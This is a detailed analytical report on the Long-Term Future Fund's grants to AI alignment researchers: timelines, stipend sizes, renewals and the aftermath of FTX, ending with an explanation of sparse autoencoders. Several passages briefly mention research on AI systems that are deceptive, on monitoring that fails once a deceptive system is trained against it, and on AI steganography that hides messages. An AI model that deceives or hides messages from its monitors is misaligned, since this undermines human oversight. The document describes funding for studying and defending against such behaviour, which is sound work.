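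On June 17 the fund stopped taking applications in rounds. Jonas Vollmer, the head of EA Funds, announced the change in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* (Jonas_, 2021). The managers now aimed to evaluate most applications within 21 days and all of them within 42. In the comments, EA Funds added that payment typically took another three and a half weeks and could take six, because it paid grants in monthly batches. It could speed up urgent cases. If the fund met these targets, a researcher could expect to wait six or seven weeks from application to payment, or twelve at worst.

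One commenter, a past grantee of the fund, knew of people who had wanted to apply when no round was open and had moved on to work they thought less valuable. When another commenter, an academic, asked about applying a year in advance, Vollmer answered that the fund would often prefer to wait and see how a project developed, but that the long lead times in academia were a good reason to apply early. One of the fund's evaluators did not object to committing money six to twelve months ahead. Researchers on a stipend could therefore apply for the next one well before they needed it, although the managers would have less new work to judge.

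Bergal, who had pushed for the change as chair, believed it helped the fund considerably by bringing in good applications that other funders could not take. It also made the managers' work harder. She wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that they had previously been able to plan around a short busy period in each round, but now had to track many separate deadlines all year. The median response time in 2022 and early 2023 was 29 days, longer than the 21-day target. By August 2023 the application form warned that the fund might not reply by an applicant's stated deadline, and encouraged people with urgent requests to apply to other funders as well.

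## Researchers funded more than once: Tegan McCaslin, John Wentworth and Alex Turner

The fund managers' comments on researchers they funded several times are the best published evidence of what it took to get another grant. Tegan McCaslin, John Wentworth and Alex Turner all received their first grants from the fund in 2019. By April 2023 the managers had approved thirteen grants to the three of them, totaling $902,312. A private funder paid for one of Wentworth's grants, and one of Turner's funded a whole team.

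| Researcher | Report or decision | Amount | Published length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin | April 2019 | $30,000 | None | Independent research on AI forecasting and strategy |
| McCaslin | November 2019 | $40,000 | None | The same |
| McCaslin | May 2021 | $80,401 | None | Continuing the same research |
| Wentworth | November 2019 | $30,000 | None | A theory of abstraction |
| Wentworth | May 2021 | $35,000 | None | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis |
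| Wentworth | December 2021 | $50,000 | 6 months | General research (paid privately) |
| Wentworth | September 2022 | $180,000 | 1 year | Applications of natural abstraction |
| Turner | April 2019 | $30,000 | None | Thesis research on mild optimisation and corrigibility |
| Turner | January 2020 | $30,000 | None | When and why AI designs seek power |
| Turner | May 2021 | $30,000 | None | Formalising how to avoid side effects |
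| Turner | 2022 | $31,500 | 12 months | Supplement to a research fellowship |
| Turner | March 2023 | $115,411 | None | Team project on controlling a network's motivations |
| Turner | April 2023 | $220,000 | 1 year | Shard theory and interpretability |

None of the eight grants up to May 2021 has a published length, so annualised rates are reliable only for the later ones. The gaps between grants are easier to work out. The payout date in the April 2019 report is March 21, just over two years before the payout date in the May 2021 report.

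### Runway for McCaslin

In early 2019, McCaslin had recently left AI Impacts, a nonprofit that researches how AI is likely to develop, and was looking for work. She applied to do her own projects on AI forecasting and strategy, ideally with or under more senior researchers. She planned to spend several hours testing whether each idea was workable before choosing which to pursue.

Oliver Habryka recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin, mainly to give her runway, the time a person can go on working before their money runs out. In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report, he argued that years of low salaries had left people who worked on existential risk with few savings. If a job didn't work out, they soon had to focus on short-term income, just when they needed time to learn from what had gone wrong and try out at other organisations. He also thought it was cheaper to help someone who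 had already earned people's trust move around the field than to bring in an equally skilled outsider, who would need a few years to earn that trust. He credited this thinking roughly to Y Combinator, which gives startups similar advice.

The argument would justify a grant to almost any trusted researcher between jobs, whatever they planned to study. It also openly favours people already in the network. Habryka had read only a little of McCaslin's work. He found it promising and thorough, but wrote that this brief assessment was not why he recommended the grant.

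He said that if McCaslin applied again in six months, mainly for solo research, he would first read much more of her work and discuss it with her at greater length. He would want to know why she had picked those questions and how exactly the answers would help to forecast progress in AI. He may have mentioned six months because he expected the $30,000 to last about that long, which would be $60,000 a year, but he did not say so.

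McCaslin received another $40,000 eight months later. Habryka reported that by then she had worked with other researchers he trusted and had enough positive testimonials to make him comfortable. She had also sent the managers early drafts comparing evolution with current deep learning systems, which he thought promising enough to fund, and others on forecasting technology ten or more years ahead.

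Habryka did not mention a conversation about how she had chosen the questions, so it is unclear whether he applied all of April's test. His writeups were brief that autumn, and he may have done more than he described. But his reasons were now clearly about her work rather than her circumstances, although donors could not yet read the drafts.

Her third grant was $80,401 in May 2021. EA Funds reported that Daniel Eth, a guest manager, supported it primarily because of what she had produced with the first two. He had read her report comparing the brains of primates and birds, and he skimmed a draft comparing how efficiently evolution and deep learning improve cognitive abilities. The draft also covered whether the same tasks are hard for both to learn. It appears to be the work that McCaslin was planning, in November 2019, to publish "soon".

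Eth thought the questions were ambitious and neglected. He thought academics would probably dismiss such research as too speculative, and that few had the right mix of expertise. People in effective altruism had done very little of it either, although evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. He thought the main weakness of both projects was their reliance on very few data points, but he suspected that more data existed and was worth finding.

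He was also somewhat sceptical that independent research was the best arrangement for McCaslin, and he used her writeup to warn other long-term independent researchers about its dangers. The largest was that their work could lose touch with the field's real concerns, though he thought McCaslin had avoided this. They could also get too little feedback, and good work could go unnoticed without an organisation to circulate it. Eth believed McCaslin's research had received less attention than it deserved, and he advised her to share unfinished work more widely, for example on the Effective Altruism Forum.

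Two years passed between the first payment and the third. If McCaslin lived on only the first two grants in that time, she had $35,000 a year. She may have had other income, but $35,000 a year would have given her little runway in the sense Habryka intended.

### Wentworth's public record

In the August 2019 discussion *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a commenter hoped to see people like Wentworth funded, and named only Turner and David Manheim as recent grantees with a real online presence. Wentworth received $30,000 in the next round. He wanted to develop a theory of abstraction for "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and to check his ideas quickly against real systems.

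Wentworth had recently attended a MIRI summer programme, where he proposed research directions that excited MIRI's researchers. Several alignment researchers had also given him strong testimonials. One of the main reasons for the grant was that he posted frequently on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. According to Habryka, several top researchers had engaged substantively with Wentworth's ideas there and commented positively. Donors could read those exchanges, but they had no access to McCaslin's drafts or Alex Zhu's private conversations with his grantees.

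In May 2021 Wentworth received $35,000 to develop tools for testing the "natural abstraction hypothesis", which holds that the concepts people use are natural enough features of the world that a trained AI system would probably arrive at similar ones. He had argued in his post "Alignment By Default" that there was a real chance this would make such a system share human aims without special effort. Four of the six managers gave the application the maximum score, one scored it lower and one did not score it.

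Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, found the project very exciting, although he did not expect the results to change his view of "alignment by default" much. He would have supported Wentworth anyway. As EA Funds reported, he thought researchers who had done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they felt comfortable pursuing ideas that excited them even if others disagreed. He added that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski shared his high opinion of Wentworth's work, and that MIRI researchers were well placed to judge research on the foundations of agency.

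All of the named judges therefore came from MIRI, where Wentworth had presented his ideas two years earlier. That is a narrow basis for something like tenure, but the scores suggest broad support among managers with different backgrounds. "Tenure" also overstates what Wentworth had, because a tenured professor does not have to apply for the next year's salary.

Later in 2021, Wentworth received a privately funded grant of $50,000. Hubinger acknowledged that it was more open-ended than Wentworth's earlier grants, but thought Wentworth was now experienced enough for that. Asya Bergal listed it among the grants that had looked most exciting to her in advance. According to EA Funds, the fund intended to pay for similar work itself in future.

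In September 2022, during a year when its stipends grew rapidly, the fund gave Wentworth his largest grant, $180,000 for a year of research on applications of natural abstraction. The table compiled by Bergal and colleagues gives only a one-line purpose for it. His annualised rate had risen from $100,000 to $180,000 in about a year, with no published reason. He may have asked for more, the fund may have raised its estimate of what he could earn elsewhere, or it may have had more money that year.

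Wentworth's opinion also helped other people get grants. In March 2023 the fund gave a team of four $167,480 to continue a project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems. None of them had an established research record. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, wrote that strong references from Wentworth and another researcher made him much more excited about it.

### Turner and a direction Habryka doubted

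Turner first applied as a third-year doctoral student in computer science. He supported himself with a teaching assistantship and asked for one or more trimesters of funding so he could spend more time on alignment. The previous summer he had designed "attainable utility preservation", a way to measure and limit how much an AI system changes its surroundings. He hoped it would make a paperclip-making machine, for example, stop at a few thousand. He also wanted to study "corrigibility", an AI system's openness to correction, and "mild optimisation", the pursuit of a goal without taking it to extremes.

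Habryka thought work on such impact measures was very unlikely to lead to concrete progress on the core problems of alignment, and various researchers he had talked to agreed. He also thought the grant might do harm by drawing attention away from better approaches or spreading philosophical assumptions that he found dubious.

Habryka admired the way Turner worked. Turner had reviewed many mathematics textbooks on LessWrong and asked readers what he should study next. He had started on important sub-problems long before finishing the usual background reading, written up his ideas clearly and sought criticism early. He had quickly made original contributions, and had recently collaborated with the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Habryka wanted many more people to follow this example. He asked readers of the Long-Term Future Fund's report to treat the $30,000 grant as an endorsement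 of Turner's process, not of his research direction.

Habryka wrote that he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not such a large one, unless other researchers he trusted had been excited about the work. He did not spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view. The researchers he consulted were evidently divided, and he gave more weight to those who were enthusiastic, without naming them or explaining why he found them more convincing. The risk was fairly modest, since this was a student's first grant and it was for $30,000.

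The Long-Term Future Fund gave Turner the second $30,000 in January 2020, outside its normal rounds, for living expenses and tuition at Oregon State University. In the fund's *September 2020* (2020), Habryka wrote that he had followed Turner's work closely and was happy with its quality. He still had doubts about the approach, but was more confident that Turner understood its philosophical problems and substantially more open to the idea that it could produce insights. Several people had told him that Turner's work had changed how they thought about alignment.

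Habryka also praised a series of posts called "Reframing Impact", in which Turner had tried hard to make his ideas understandable. Habryka argued that researchers often explain new ideas badly and leave everyone else to struggle with clumsy terms and formulas.

In May 2021 the fund gave Turner a third grant, of $30,000, to continue and perhaps finish formalising his work on impact measures. Habryka did not investigate this application in much detail because he had already examined the previous two and thought the case was very similar. He mentioned further research that seemed good to him, new references, and Turner's help to other promising researchers, then quoted at length from his earlier writeups. EA Funds listed the second grant there as a September 2020 grant, using the date of the report in which it had appeared. Turner had waited ten months for that grant, but the listed date makes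 the wait look like about eighteen.

Turner's 2022 grant was a twelve-month, $31,500 supplement to a research fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. The table by Bergal and colleagues has no row for it under his name, and it appears only in Habryka's 2023 writeup of a later grant. The list of past grants in that writeup starts in 2020 and omits Turner's first grant. Habryka also wrote that only the first grant on his list had a public explanation, although he had published one for the 2021 grant too.

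### The $220,000 stipend

Turner's grants in 2023 were much larger. In March the fund approved $115,411 for a project he led on "steering vectors", which change an AI model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it runs. The money covered travel, office space and stipends, with payments to five team members. Habryka did not say whether Turner was one of the five, so the total doesn't show how much, if anything, Turner himself received.

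In April the fund approved a $220,000 stipend for Turner to spend a year on shard theory and mechanistic interpretability. Shard theory is an account of how a system's inner values form in response to rewards in training, and mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network produces its behaviour. The ARM Fund's *Grants*, which lists some of the awards its managers had recommended under the Long-Term Future Fund, also includes this stipend.

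The sources disagree only about the date. The ARM Fund's *Alexander Turner* gives January 1, 2023, but Bergal and colleagues put the decision in April 2023. April is probably more accurate, since their table records the month of each decision and January 1 may stand for the year. The grant was still unpaid when Habryka wrote about it. The Long-Term Future Fund presumably paid it later, because the ARM Fund credits the grant with one paper.

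Habryka explained the amount by citing the 70% rule and his allowance of 20 to 40% for self-employment. Together, these would give $220,000 to someone who could earn about $224,000 to $262,000 in industry. Without the self-employment allowance, the industry figure would be about $314,000. Habryka did not publish his estimate of Turner's earning power. The ARM Fund acknowledged that the stipend was on the high side for the fund and justified it by Turner's competitive earning potential and the quality of his research.

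Habryka was no longer sure about the method. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had helped fund effective altruism, he thought the fund might do better to pay much lower stipends and accept the loss of some talented people, so that it could cope better with sudden drops in funding.

### Paying for someone else's judgement

By 2023 Habryka was recommending more than seven times the amount of Turner's first grant, though he still disagreed strongly with most of Turner's research directions. He nevertheless thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years. His reason, which had developed since 2019, was that Turner had found more of interest than Habryka expected in approaches Habryka had thought fruitless. Habryka considered it more important to reward work that showed he was partly wrong than work whose effects he could already predict.

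In 2020, Habryka had made the related argument that a promising approach many people doubt is generally more valuable to pursue than one everyone already likes, because if one researcher drops it, nobody else is likely to pick it up. Taken alone, this argument could justify almost any unpopular project, but Habryka also wanted high-quality work within the chosen direction and praise from people who understood it better than he did.

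There were also drawbacks. Habryka regretted that Turner had presented his theorems on power-seeking in such a formal, academic way, because readers kept overestimating what they proved, and Turner seemed to regret it too. A manager who had insisted on directing the research might have avoided this, though it was not quite the harm Habryka had feared in 2019.

Hubinger's idea of tenure was similar to Habryka's reasoning, but he did not limit it to experienced researchers. In the same round as Wentworth's $35,000, he recommended $3,273 for David Reber to build a demonstration of an idea by Michael Cohen, the Oxford doctoral student. Hubinger had mixed feelings about the project, but thought Cohen's record justified supporting a collaborator Cohen was excited about. James Bernardi later replaced Reber as Cohen's collaborator.

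Manheim's case is the clearest example of what could end this sort of trust. Habryka trusted Manheim in August 2019 partly because Manheim shared his thinking openly online, and warned that he would hesitate to recommend another grant if Manheim suddenly stopped. In May 2021 Manheim received $80,000 for a group project on the structure of AI risk, and Habryka wrote that he had seen no evidence against his earlier view.

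### What a renewal required

In the writeups, the managers treated each renewal as a new application and never promised McCaslin, Wentworth or Turner further money. The fund did sometimes commit to later payments in advance. In 2021 it shared the cost of a grant to Josh Jacobson, who was researching ways to improve the safety and productivity of people working on the long-term future. He had asked for $106,000 for a year. According to EA Funds, he received half at the start and could have the rest if his six-month progress report was satisfactory.

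The managers sometimes warned grantees that their funding was likely to stop. In November 2019 Habryka advised Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg to look for independent funding after her second grant for writing fiction, and the fund did not plan another grant to Roam Research, which made a note-taking tool. Both had a plausible chance of finding money elsewhere. Independent alignment researchers had fewer alternatives, and McCaslin, Wentworth and Turner received no such public warning.

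The managers also varied in how closely they reviewed renewals. McCaslin and Turner both received third grants in May 2021, but Eth reviewed McCaslin's research at length, while Habryka relied mostly on what he already knew about Turner. The difference may have been reasonable, since McCaslin was asking for nearly three times as much and Eth was new to her case.

Joe Collman, who worked on AI safety via debate, received $10,000 in 2019 and $25,000 in 2020, and the fund gave him another $35,000 in July 2021. Adam Gleave thought Collman had found a new problem with debate and had a promising idea for improving it, but there was no detailed account of the idea to assess. Gleave would usually expect a clear record of successful projects after several years of funding, but he gave him the benefit of the doubt because Collman had chosen risky problems that might not produce results quickly. In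 the report by Bergal and colleagues, Gleave said he would give more weight to concrete output in any future renewal.

Habryka told McCaslin in 2019 that the next application would need more evidence, and Gleave gave a similar warning, but neither specified how much evidence or in what form. Drafts were enough for McCaslin's second grant, while public posts and other researchers' opinions helped Wentworth and Turner considerably. The fund did not publish rejected applications, so there is no way to tell how often it turned down applications with similar evidence, or whether any of the three applied unsuccessfully between the grants on record.

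## The rapid growth of stipends, January 2022 to April 2023

In 2021, fund managers could explain McCaslin's and Collman's third grants at some length, partly because they had few grants to cover. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund made 327 grants, and Bergal and colleagues covered them all in a single report.

From January 2022 to April 2023, the managers recommended $13.0 million in grants, and the fund paid out $12.16 million. The top of the page gives a total of $12.6 million, which matches neither figure. The acceptance rate was 37.4%, or 50.0% excluding applications rejected at first glance, and the median response time was 29 days. Fifty-two grantees, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, asked not to have their grants reported publicly.

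An applicant's real chances may have been lower than 37.4%. The fund received an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, or almost 1,200 in total. The 327 successful applications were about 28% of these. Some of the others may have been withdrawn or still awaiting a decision.

Most of the growth came from making more grants rather than larger ones. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020, and 263 worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. The average grant fell from about $38,000 to about $35,000. But the later average includes some payments far below the old $10,000 minimum, such as the $745 that Ardysatrio Haroen received in August 2022 to take part in a machine learning safety course, so the typical full-time stipend may well have grown.

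### Six stipends, from $12,000 to $140,000 a year

The six stipends below show how much the rates varied. Conmy's came just after the sixteen months but is otherwise similar.

| Researcher | Date | Amount | Length | Annualised rate | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | February 2022 | $30,103 | 9 months | $40,137 | Research alongside a PhD |
| Gergely Szucs | June 2022 | $70,000 | 6 months | $140,000 | An overview of alignment research |
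| Nicky Pochinkov | September 2022 | $50,000 | 6 months | $100,000 | Research after MATS |
| Anshuman Radhakrishnan | October 2022 | $55,000 | 6 months | $110,000 | Upskilling in machine learning |
| Iván Godoy | April 2023 | $6,000 | 6 months | $12,000 | Upskilling and research |
| Arthur Conmy | July 2023 | $52,000 | 6 months | $104,000 | Interpretability research |

Two sources give different dates for Hobbhahn's grant. Bergal and colleagues list $30,103 for "Research on AI safety", decided in February 2022, and give no length. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* describes a nine-month stipend of the same amount, awarded on July 1, 2022. These are almost certainly one grant, since two grants are unlikely to have exactly the same budget. February is probably the better date, because the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's date for Turner's stipend also seems to have been wrong.

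Hobbhahn did the research alongside a PhD in Tübingen. The managers liked his posts on the Alignment Forum and noted that he held a highly selective German scholarship for gifted students. His rate was low for the period, perhaps because he had other income as a doctoral student, though the managers did not mention any. In May 2022 the fund gave him another $50,000 to pilot a programme that would help promising people move into AI safety faster. This grant was for a separate project and was not a renewal.

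Hobbhahn later published several papers with senior researchers and founded Apollo Research, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and studies how they work. That is an excellent outcome for $30,103, if the grant contributed much to it. But the AI Risk Mitigation Fund lists only some of the past awards, and presumably leaves out the disappointing ones, so his success is weak evidence of what a typical stipend achieved.

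Conmy received his $52,000 to work for six months with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. He was studying a circuit that helps a language model finish a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. He wanted to know why some of the circuit's components, called negative name mover heads, make the right name less likely. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Arthur Conmy* cites Conmy's earlier work and Nanda's mentoring as reasons for the grant. Conmy had co-written *Interpretability in the Wild*, which had impressed the managers, and Nanda had already guided another junior researcher, Wes Gurnee, to a paper they thought excellent. Conmy's team produced one paper early in the grant period.

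The fund paid Szucs and Godoy for six months each, but Szucs's rate was almost twelve times Godoy's. Szucs planned to write an overview of the state of alignment research and begin contributing to it. Godoy wanted to study and do research full-time, probably on the theory of agents, and to start a group in Buenos Aires for people interested in MIRI's work. Under the fund's 70% rule, Szucs's stipend would correspond to potential industry pay of $200,000, and Godoy's to about $17,000. Lower wages in Argentina may explain part of the gap, and Godoy may also have asked for very little.

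### Paying people to learn

Radhakrishnan's upskilling grant had a higher annualised rate than Pochinkov's research stipend. Other upskilling grants also had high rates. Chu Chen received $96,000 for a year of upskilling in technical alignment research. An anonymous applicant received $65,000, or $130,000 annualised, to spend six months on a project and a curriculum written by Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher. These rates would make sense if the managers based them on what the applicants could have earned elsewhere rather than on their readiness to do research.

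Caleb Parikh defended the size of the fund's stipends on the same grounds. In an appendix to the April 2023 report, he wrote that many grantees could easily get jobs in finance or at large technology companies, and that some could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI laboratories. He expected smaller grants to push some of them into those jobs. But under the 70% rule, a salary of $400,000 would correspond to a stipend of $280,000, and even Turner's $220,000 was well below that. Either the managers did not fully apply the rule to people who could earn that much, or those people asked for less.

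The argument is weaker for someone who is still learning, because donors have to trust that the person will later do useful work. The fund's legal team asked for a note on this in the report. According to the note, one of the fund's charitable purposes is to encourage qualified people to study catastrophic risks and perhaps change careers. A commenter on the forum copy asked how many recipients of upskilling grants were doing useful work in the field several years later. A reply on the fund's behalf said that nothing was public yet, that informal internal checks had made the grants look fairly useful, and that the fund was planning retrospective evaluations, with outside groups if possible.

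### Stipends after MATS

The fund helped create some of the demand for its own stipends. In June 2022 it gave $316,000 to MATS, then called SERI MATS, for an eight-week programme that paired promising alignment researchers with established mentors. Parikh thought the programme was vital because junior researchers had previously had very few ways to try alignment research, and often found mentors through cold emails or at conferences. He thought its drawback was that it led less naturally to a supervised job than an internship at an organisation did. Many participants instead continued with the same mentor or did independent projects on grants from the fund.

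Seven grants on the April 2023 list paid for research that continued from MATS. Six went to individuals and one to the team of four working on dishonesty in AI systems. Their rates were remarkably similar:

- Jeremy Gillen received $40,000 for six months, or $80,000 annualised, to continue work on alignment problems in a form of reinforcement learning.
- The team of four received $167,480 for six months, which comes to $83,740 a year per person if they shared it equally.
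- Matt MacDermott, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi and an anonymous researcher received money for three, four and six months respectively, at exactly $8,000 a month each.
- Pochinkov and David Udell both had an annualised rate of $100,000, though Udell's grant covered a full year and Pochinkov's covered six months.

Chen's upskilling grant and a year-long research stipend for Garrett Baker also came to $8,000 a month. Bergal and colleagues mention no standard rate, so applicants may have told each other what they asked for, or a manager may have used the figure as a rule of thumb. People leaving MATS seem to have had a fairly predictable income while their grants lasted, unlike people on upskilling grants.

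One of Feuillade-Montixi's two mentors, Nicholas Kees Dupuis, was also a grantee of the fund. Feuillade-Montixi wanted to work on "cyborgism", the use of language models as an extension of a researcher's own thinking. A month before funding him, the fund had approved $120,000 for Dupuis to spend a year developing ways for language models to help with alignment research.

### Six months as the usual length

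Purpose lines rarely included the grant's length before June 2022, which is why Hobbhahn's entry lacks one. Across the whole list, about 70 entries for technical alignment research or training do include a length. Of these, 26 are for six months and 15 are for a year. The rest range from three weeks to two years, most commonly three or four months.

The fund appears never to have published a reason for preferring six months, and it may not have had a deliberate policy. Applicants proposed their own projects and budgets, and they could see from earlier lists what others had received.

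Adam Gleave's answers in the Long-Term Future Fund's question session in December 2020 are the nearest thing to an explanation. He said the fund was willing to support projects that would probably fail, in the hope of a few large successes, but did not want to renew a grant that clearly wasn't working, so the bar for renewals tended to be higher. He also thought employers were reluctant to hire people who might turn out either very good or very bad, because firing people harms morale and internships take a lot of supervision. A period of funded independent work would give such people something to show an employer. He called this "bridge" funding for people who were not quite ready to be hired but probably would be in the next few years.

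These are good reasons for short grants, but they would apply just as well to four months or nine. Gleave was also talking about a period of years, which might require several grants in a row. Another possible influence is the way the managers budgeted. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) mentions that by 2023 they were comparing which projects the fund could support at different levels of spending per six months, but it does not connect this with the length of stipends.

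A six-month stipend left little time to produce results before the next application. If a decision took the median 29 days and payment took the three and a half weeks that EA Funds called typical in 2021, a researcher had to reapply after just over four months to avoid a gap in funding. With the same waits, MacDermott's three-month stipend would have left only about five weeks of work to report. Half of applicants waited longer than the median for a decision, so a cautious researcher would have applied earlier.

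### Fifteen explanations for 327 grants

The managers published longer writeups for less than 5% of the grants. In July 2021, by contrast, Bergal and colleagues had covered 18 grants, many in great detail, though that report was also substantially delayed. When EA Funds' project lead announced the public database, he praised the old reports but said he would rather managers spent their limited time evaluating applications.

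Joseph Bloom's grant, which has both a one-line entry and a writeup, shows how much information this removed. In the writeup, Thomas Larsen added that Bloom had already found circuits in a decision transformer in a simple test environment, and that a reference had placed him among the top three participants in ARENA, a technical training course. Larsen expected that without the grant, Bloom would look for other funding and then for an engineering job at a safety organisation. He encouraged Bloom to apply for those jobs anyway, because he thought people were generally more productive in organisations. But the competition was so strong that he thought Bloom probably wouldn't get one, in which case paying him to work independently seemed like a good idea.

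That last point is important for judging any stipend, but the one-line entries never include it. Pochinkov's entry, for instance, describes his project as trying to understand how machine learning models work. Donors can't tell from it whether he had a job offer, who had recommended him or what the managers thought of his results at MATS.

One-line entries also omit a manager's doubts. Oliver Habryka again relied largely on references for Vanessa Kosoy's 2023 grant, and wrote that he did not particularly trust his own predictions about the effects of her work. Larsen thought the MATS team's method might help developers notice that an AI system was being deceptive, but would stop working if they trained the system against it. He therefore thought it was not very useful towards a full solution, but that better monitoring might persuade people to stop before building something more dangerous.

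Bergal and colleagues did not say how they chose which grants to write up, and the selection is a poor guide to the other grants. Two of the three individual alignment researchers included, Turner and Kosoy, were established researchers whom the fund had supported before. None of the fifteen writeups explains a grant for upskilling. The amounts also need care, since one writeup gives $54,543 for an event for winners of an alignment contest, while the list gives $72,000 for what appears to be the same event.

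A commenter whose organisation treats patients in rural Uganda said the explanations in the writeups made him more comfortable with what AI safety funders were doing. He still found it hard to accept paying one person $100,000 for six months of work when the same money could treat more than 50,000 patients. With a one-line entry, a reader like him sees the amount but no argument for spending it.

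### Back-of-envelope estimates

Another commenter asked how often the managers tried to calculate a grant's value, for example with a back-of-the-envelope estimate. The person replying for the fund was unsure, since each manager could decide whether to make one, but guessed that managers did so explicitly for 5 to 20% of grants, which would be about 16 to 65 of the 327. Managers often received similar applications, so they didn't necessarily need to repeat the calculation each time.

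One manager had made estimates for whole classes of grants, including grants to independent researchers, and then mostly used rough rules for individual applications. Another more often compared an application with a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making. If a breakeven grant cost $20,000 and an applicant wanted $50,000, the manager would ask whether two grants like the applicant's were likely to do more good than five breakeven grants, which would cost the same in total.

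This method at least takes cost into account, since a stipend as large as Szucs's has to look better than several smaller ones. But the result depends on how well the manager can judge both sides of the comparison, and the manager can make that comparison without writing anything down. None of the fifteen writeups includes a full calculation. The closest is Parikh's account of a workshop in Japan run by Conjecture, an AI safety company. Because he had concerns about Conjecture and about whether it would have held the workshop anyway, he treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as he otherwise would have. He did not claim the figure was particularly reliable.

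### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, alignment researchers could also seek money from the much larger FTX Future Fund, which supported projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*, it opened in February 2022 with plans to distribute at least $100 million that year, and shut down in November when FTX collapsed. That planned minimum was about eight times what the Long-Term Future Fund paid out in the sixteen months to April 2023.

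Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had been promised FTX funding but had not received some or all of it. It also invited people who had received the money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors.

Asya Bergal wrote that the collapse brought the Long-Term Future Fund more applications and made each decision harder, because there was less money in the field and mistakes had worse consequences. Work on the aftermath overwhelmed at least one manager. Bergal thought the fund had become significantly less reliable, especially in the eight months after the collapse, and apologised to the applicants affected. But applications had begun rising well before November. They almost doubled from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022, then reached 90 a month in 2023.

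In the list of grants, decisions fell from 19 in November 2022 to three in December, then recovered to 13 in January and 29 in March. This is consistent with a serious disruption, though holidays probably account for some of the December drop.

At the end of 2022 the managers also raised the score an application needed for funding. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year, assuming the managers had scored consistently. They did not say which grants these were, so nobody outside the fund can tell whether they were mainly upskilling grants, expensive stipends or something else. Linchuan Zhang, another manager, described the change by looking back at the $200,000 he had recommended for a forecasting platform in early 2022. By June 2023 he thought the same sum was arguably much more costly to spend.

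FTX's collapse made one former manager doubt the fund's whole approach. The manager had left because of work on the board of Effective Ventures, the fund's host charity, after FTX failed. In a comment on Bergal's reflections, the manager said they had not returned because they had grown more sceptical about moving money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". They suggested hiring full-time managers from a wider pool, even if those managers had less expertise, and giving them more support.

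## Stipends renewed every six months: Logan Smith, Hoagy Cunningham and sparse autoencoders

Six months was the most common stated length for an alignment stipend by 2023, but the fund rarely described what happened when someone lived on such stipends for years. The clearest published case is Logan Smith, an independent researcher who worked on several alignment topics. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the fund had supported Smith for two years with $40,000 every six months, or $80,000 a year. It had also supported Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of a paper he and Smith wrote with others on the inner workings of language models.

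### What the grants were for

| Researcher | Decision | Amount | Length | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | January 2022 | $40,000 | Probably 6 months | Language-model tools that help alignment researchers by giving feedback and generating content |
| Smith | September 2022 | $40,000 | 6 months | Continued work on shard theory |
| Smith | October 2023 | $40,000 | Probably 6 months | Further work on sparse autoencoders |
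| Cunningham | October 2022 | $20,000 | 6 months | Preventing steganography in interpretable representations |
| Cunningham | October 2023 | $35,923 | None | A paper on sparse coding, and future research |

Each of Smith's grants was for the same amount but a different purpose, so the fund seems to have been paying for Smith's time rather than costing each project separately. Smith may also have changed topics partway through the first grant, since the second was for "continued" work on shard theory, which was not in the first grant's stated purpose. That would fit the flexible approach Oliver Habryka described in 2019.

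The heading above Smith's 2024 writeup describes a six-month stipend for language-model tools, but the writeup and the October 2023 entry in the list of grants are about sparse autoencoders. The heading appears to reuse the description of the January 2022 grant, so both grants were probably for six months.

A grant may also be missing from the fund's lists. Two years at $40,000 every six months would take four grants, worth $160,000, but the lists include only three, worth $120,000. Thirteen months passed between the second and the third, so the missing one would probably date from spring 2023. None of the anonymous grants in the two reports is for $40,000. Smith may have asked the fund to leave a grant out, or the 2024 description may be slightly imprecise. If there were only three grants, Smith received about $53,000 a year from January 2022 to March 2024, well below the annualised rate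 of $80,000.

Cunningham's first grant paid $40,000 a year, half of Smith's rate. Cunningham wanted to use several AI agents to prevent steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. An AI system might do this by hiding other information in a representation that people seem able to understand.

The second grant was partly for drafting a paper by the end of a phase of the MATS mentoring programme. The fund dated the decision to October 2023, a month after the paper on sparse autoencoders appeared. A grant's stated purpose usually came from the application, so Cunningham had probably applied before finishing the paper, in which case the grant paid at least partly for work already done.

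### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers want to know what these numbers represent, but looking at one neuron at a time often doesn't help, because the same neuron might respond to French text, computer code and the names of rivers. One explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more features of the text to represent than it has neurons, so it uses a different combination of neurons for each feature, and the combinations overlap.

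A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler neural network that tries to separate the overlapping features. It turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list, c, and then uses c to rebuild the original. For example, it might turn 512 activations into 2,048 possible features. During training, it adjusts itself to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term measures how far x̂ is from the original, so keeping it small makes the autoencoder accurate. The second term adds up the sizes of all the entries in c, which pushes most of them to zero. α sets the balance between the two terms.

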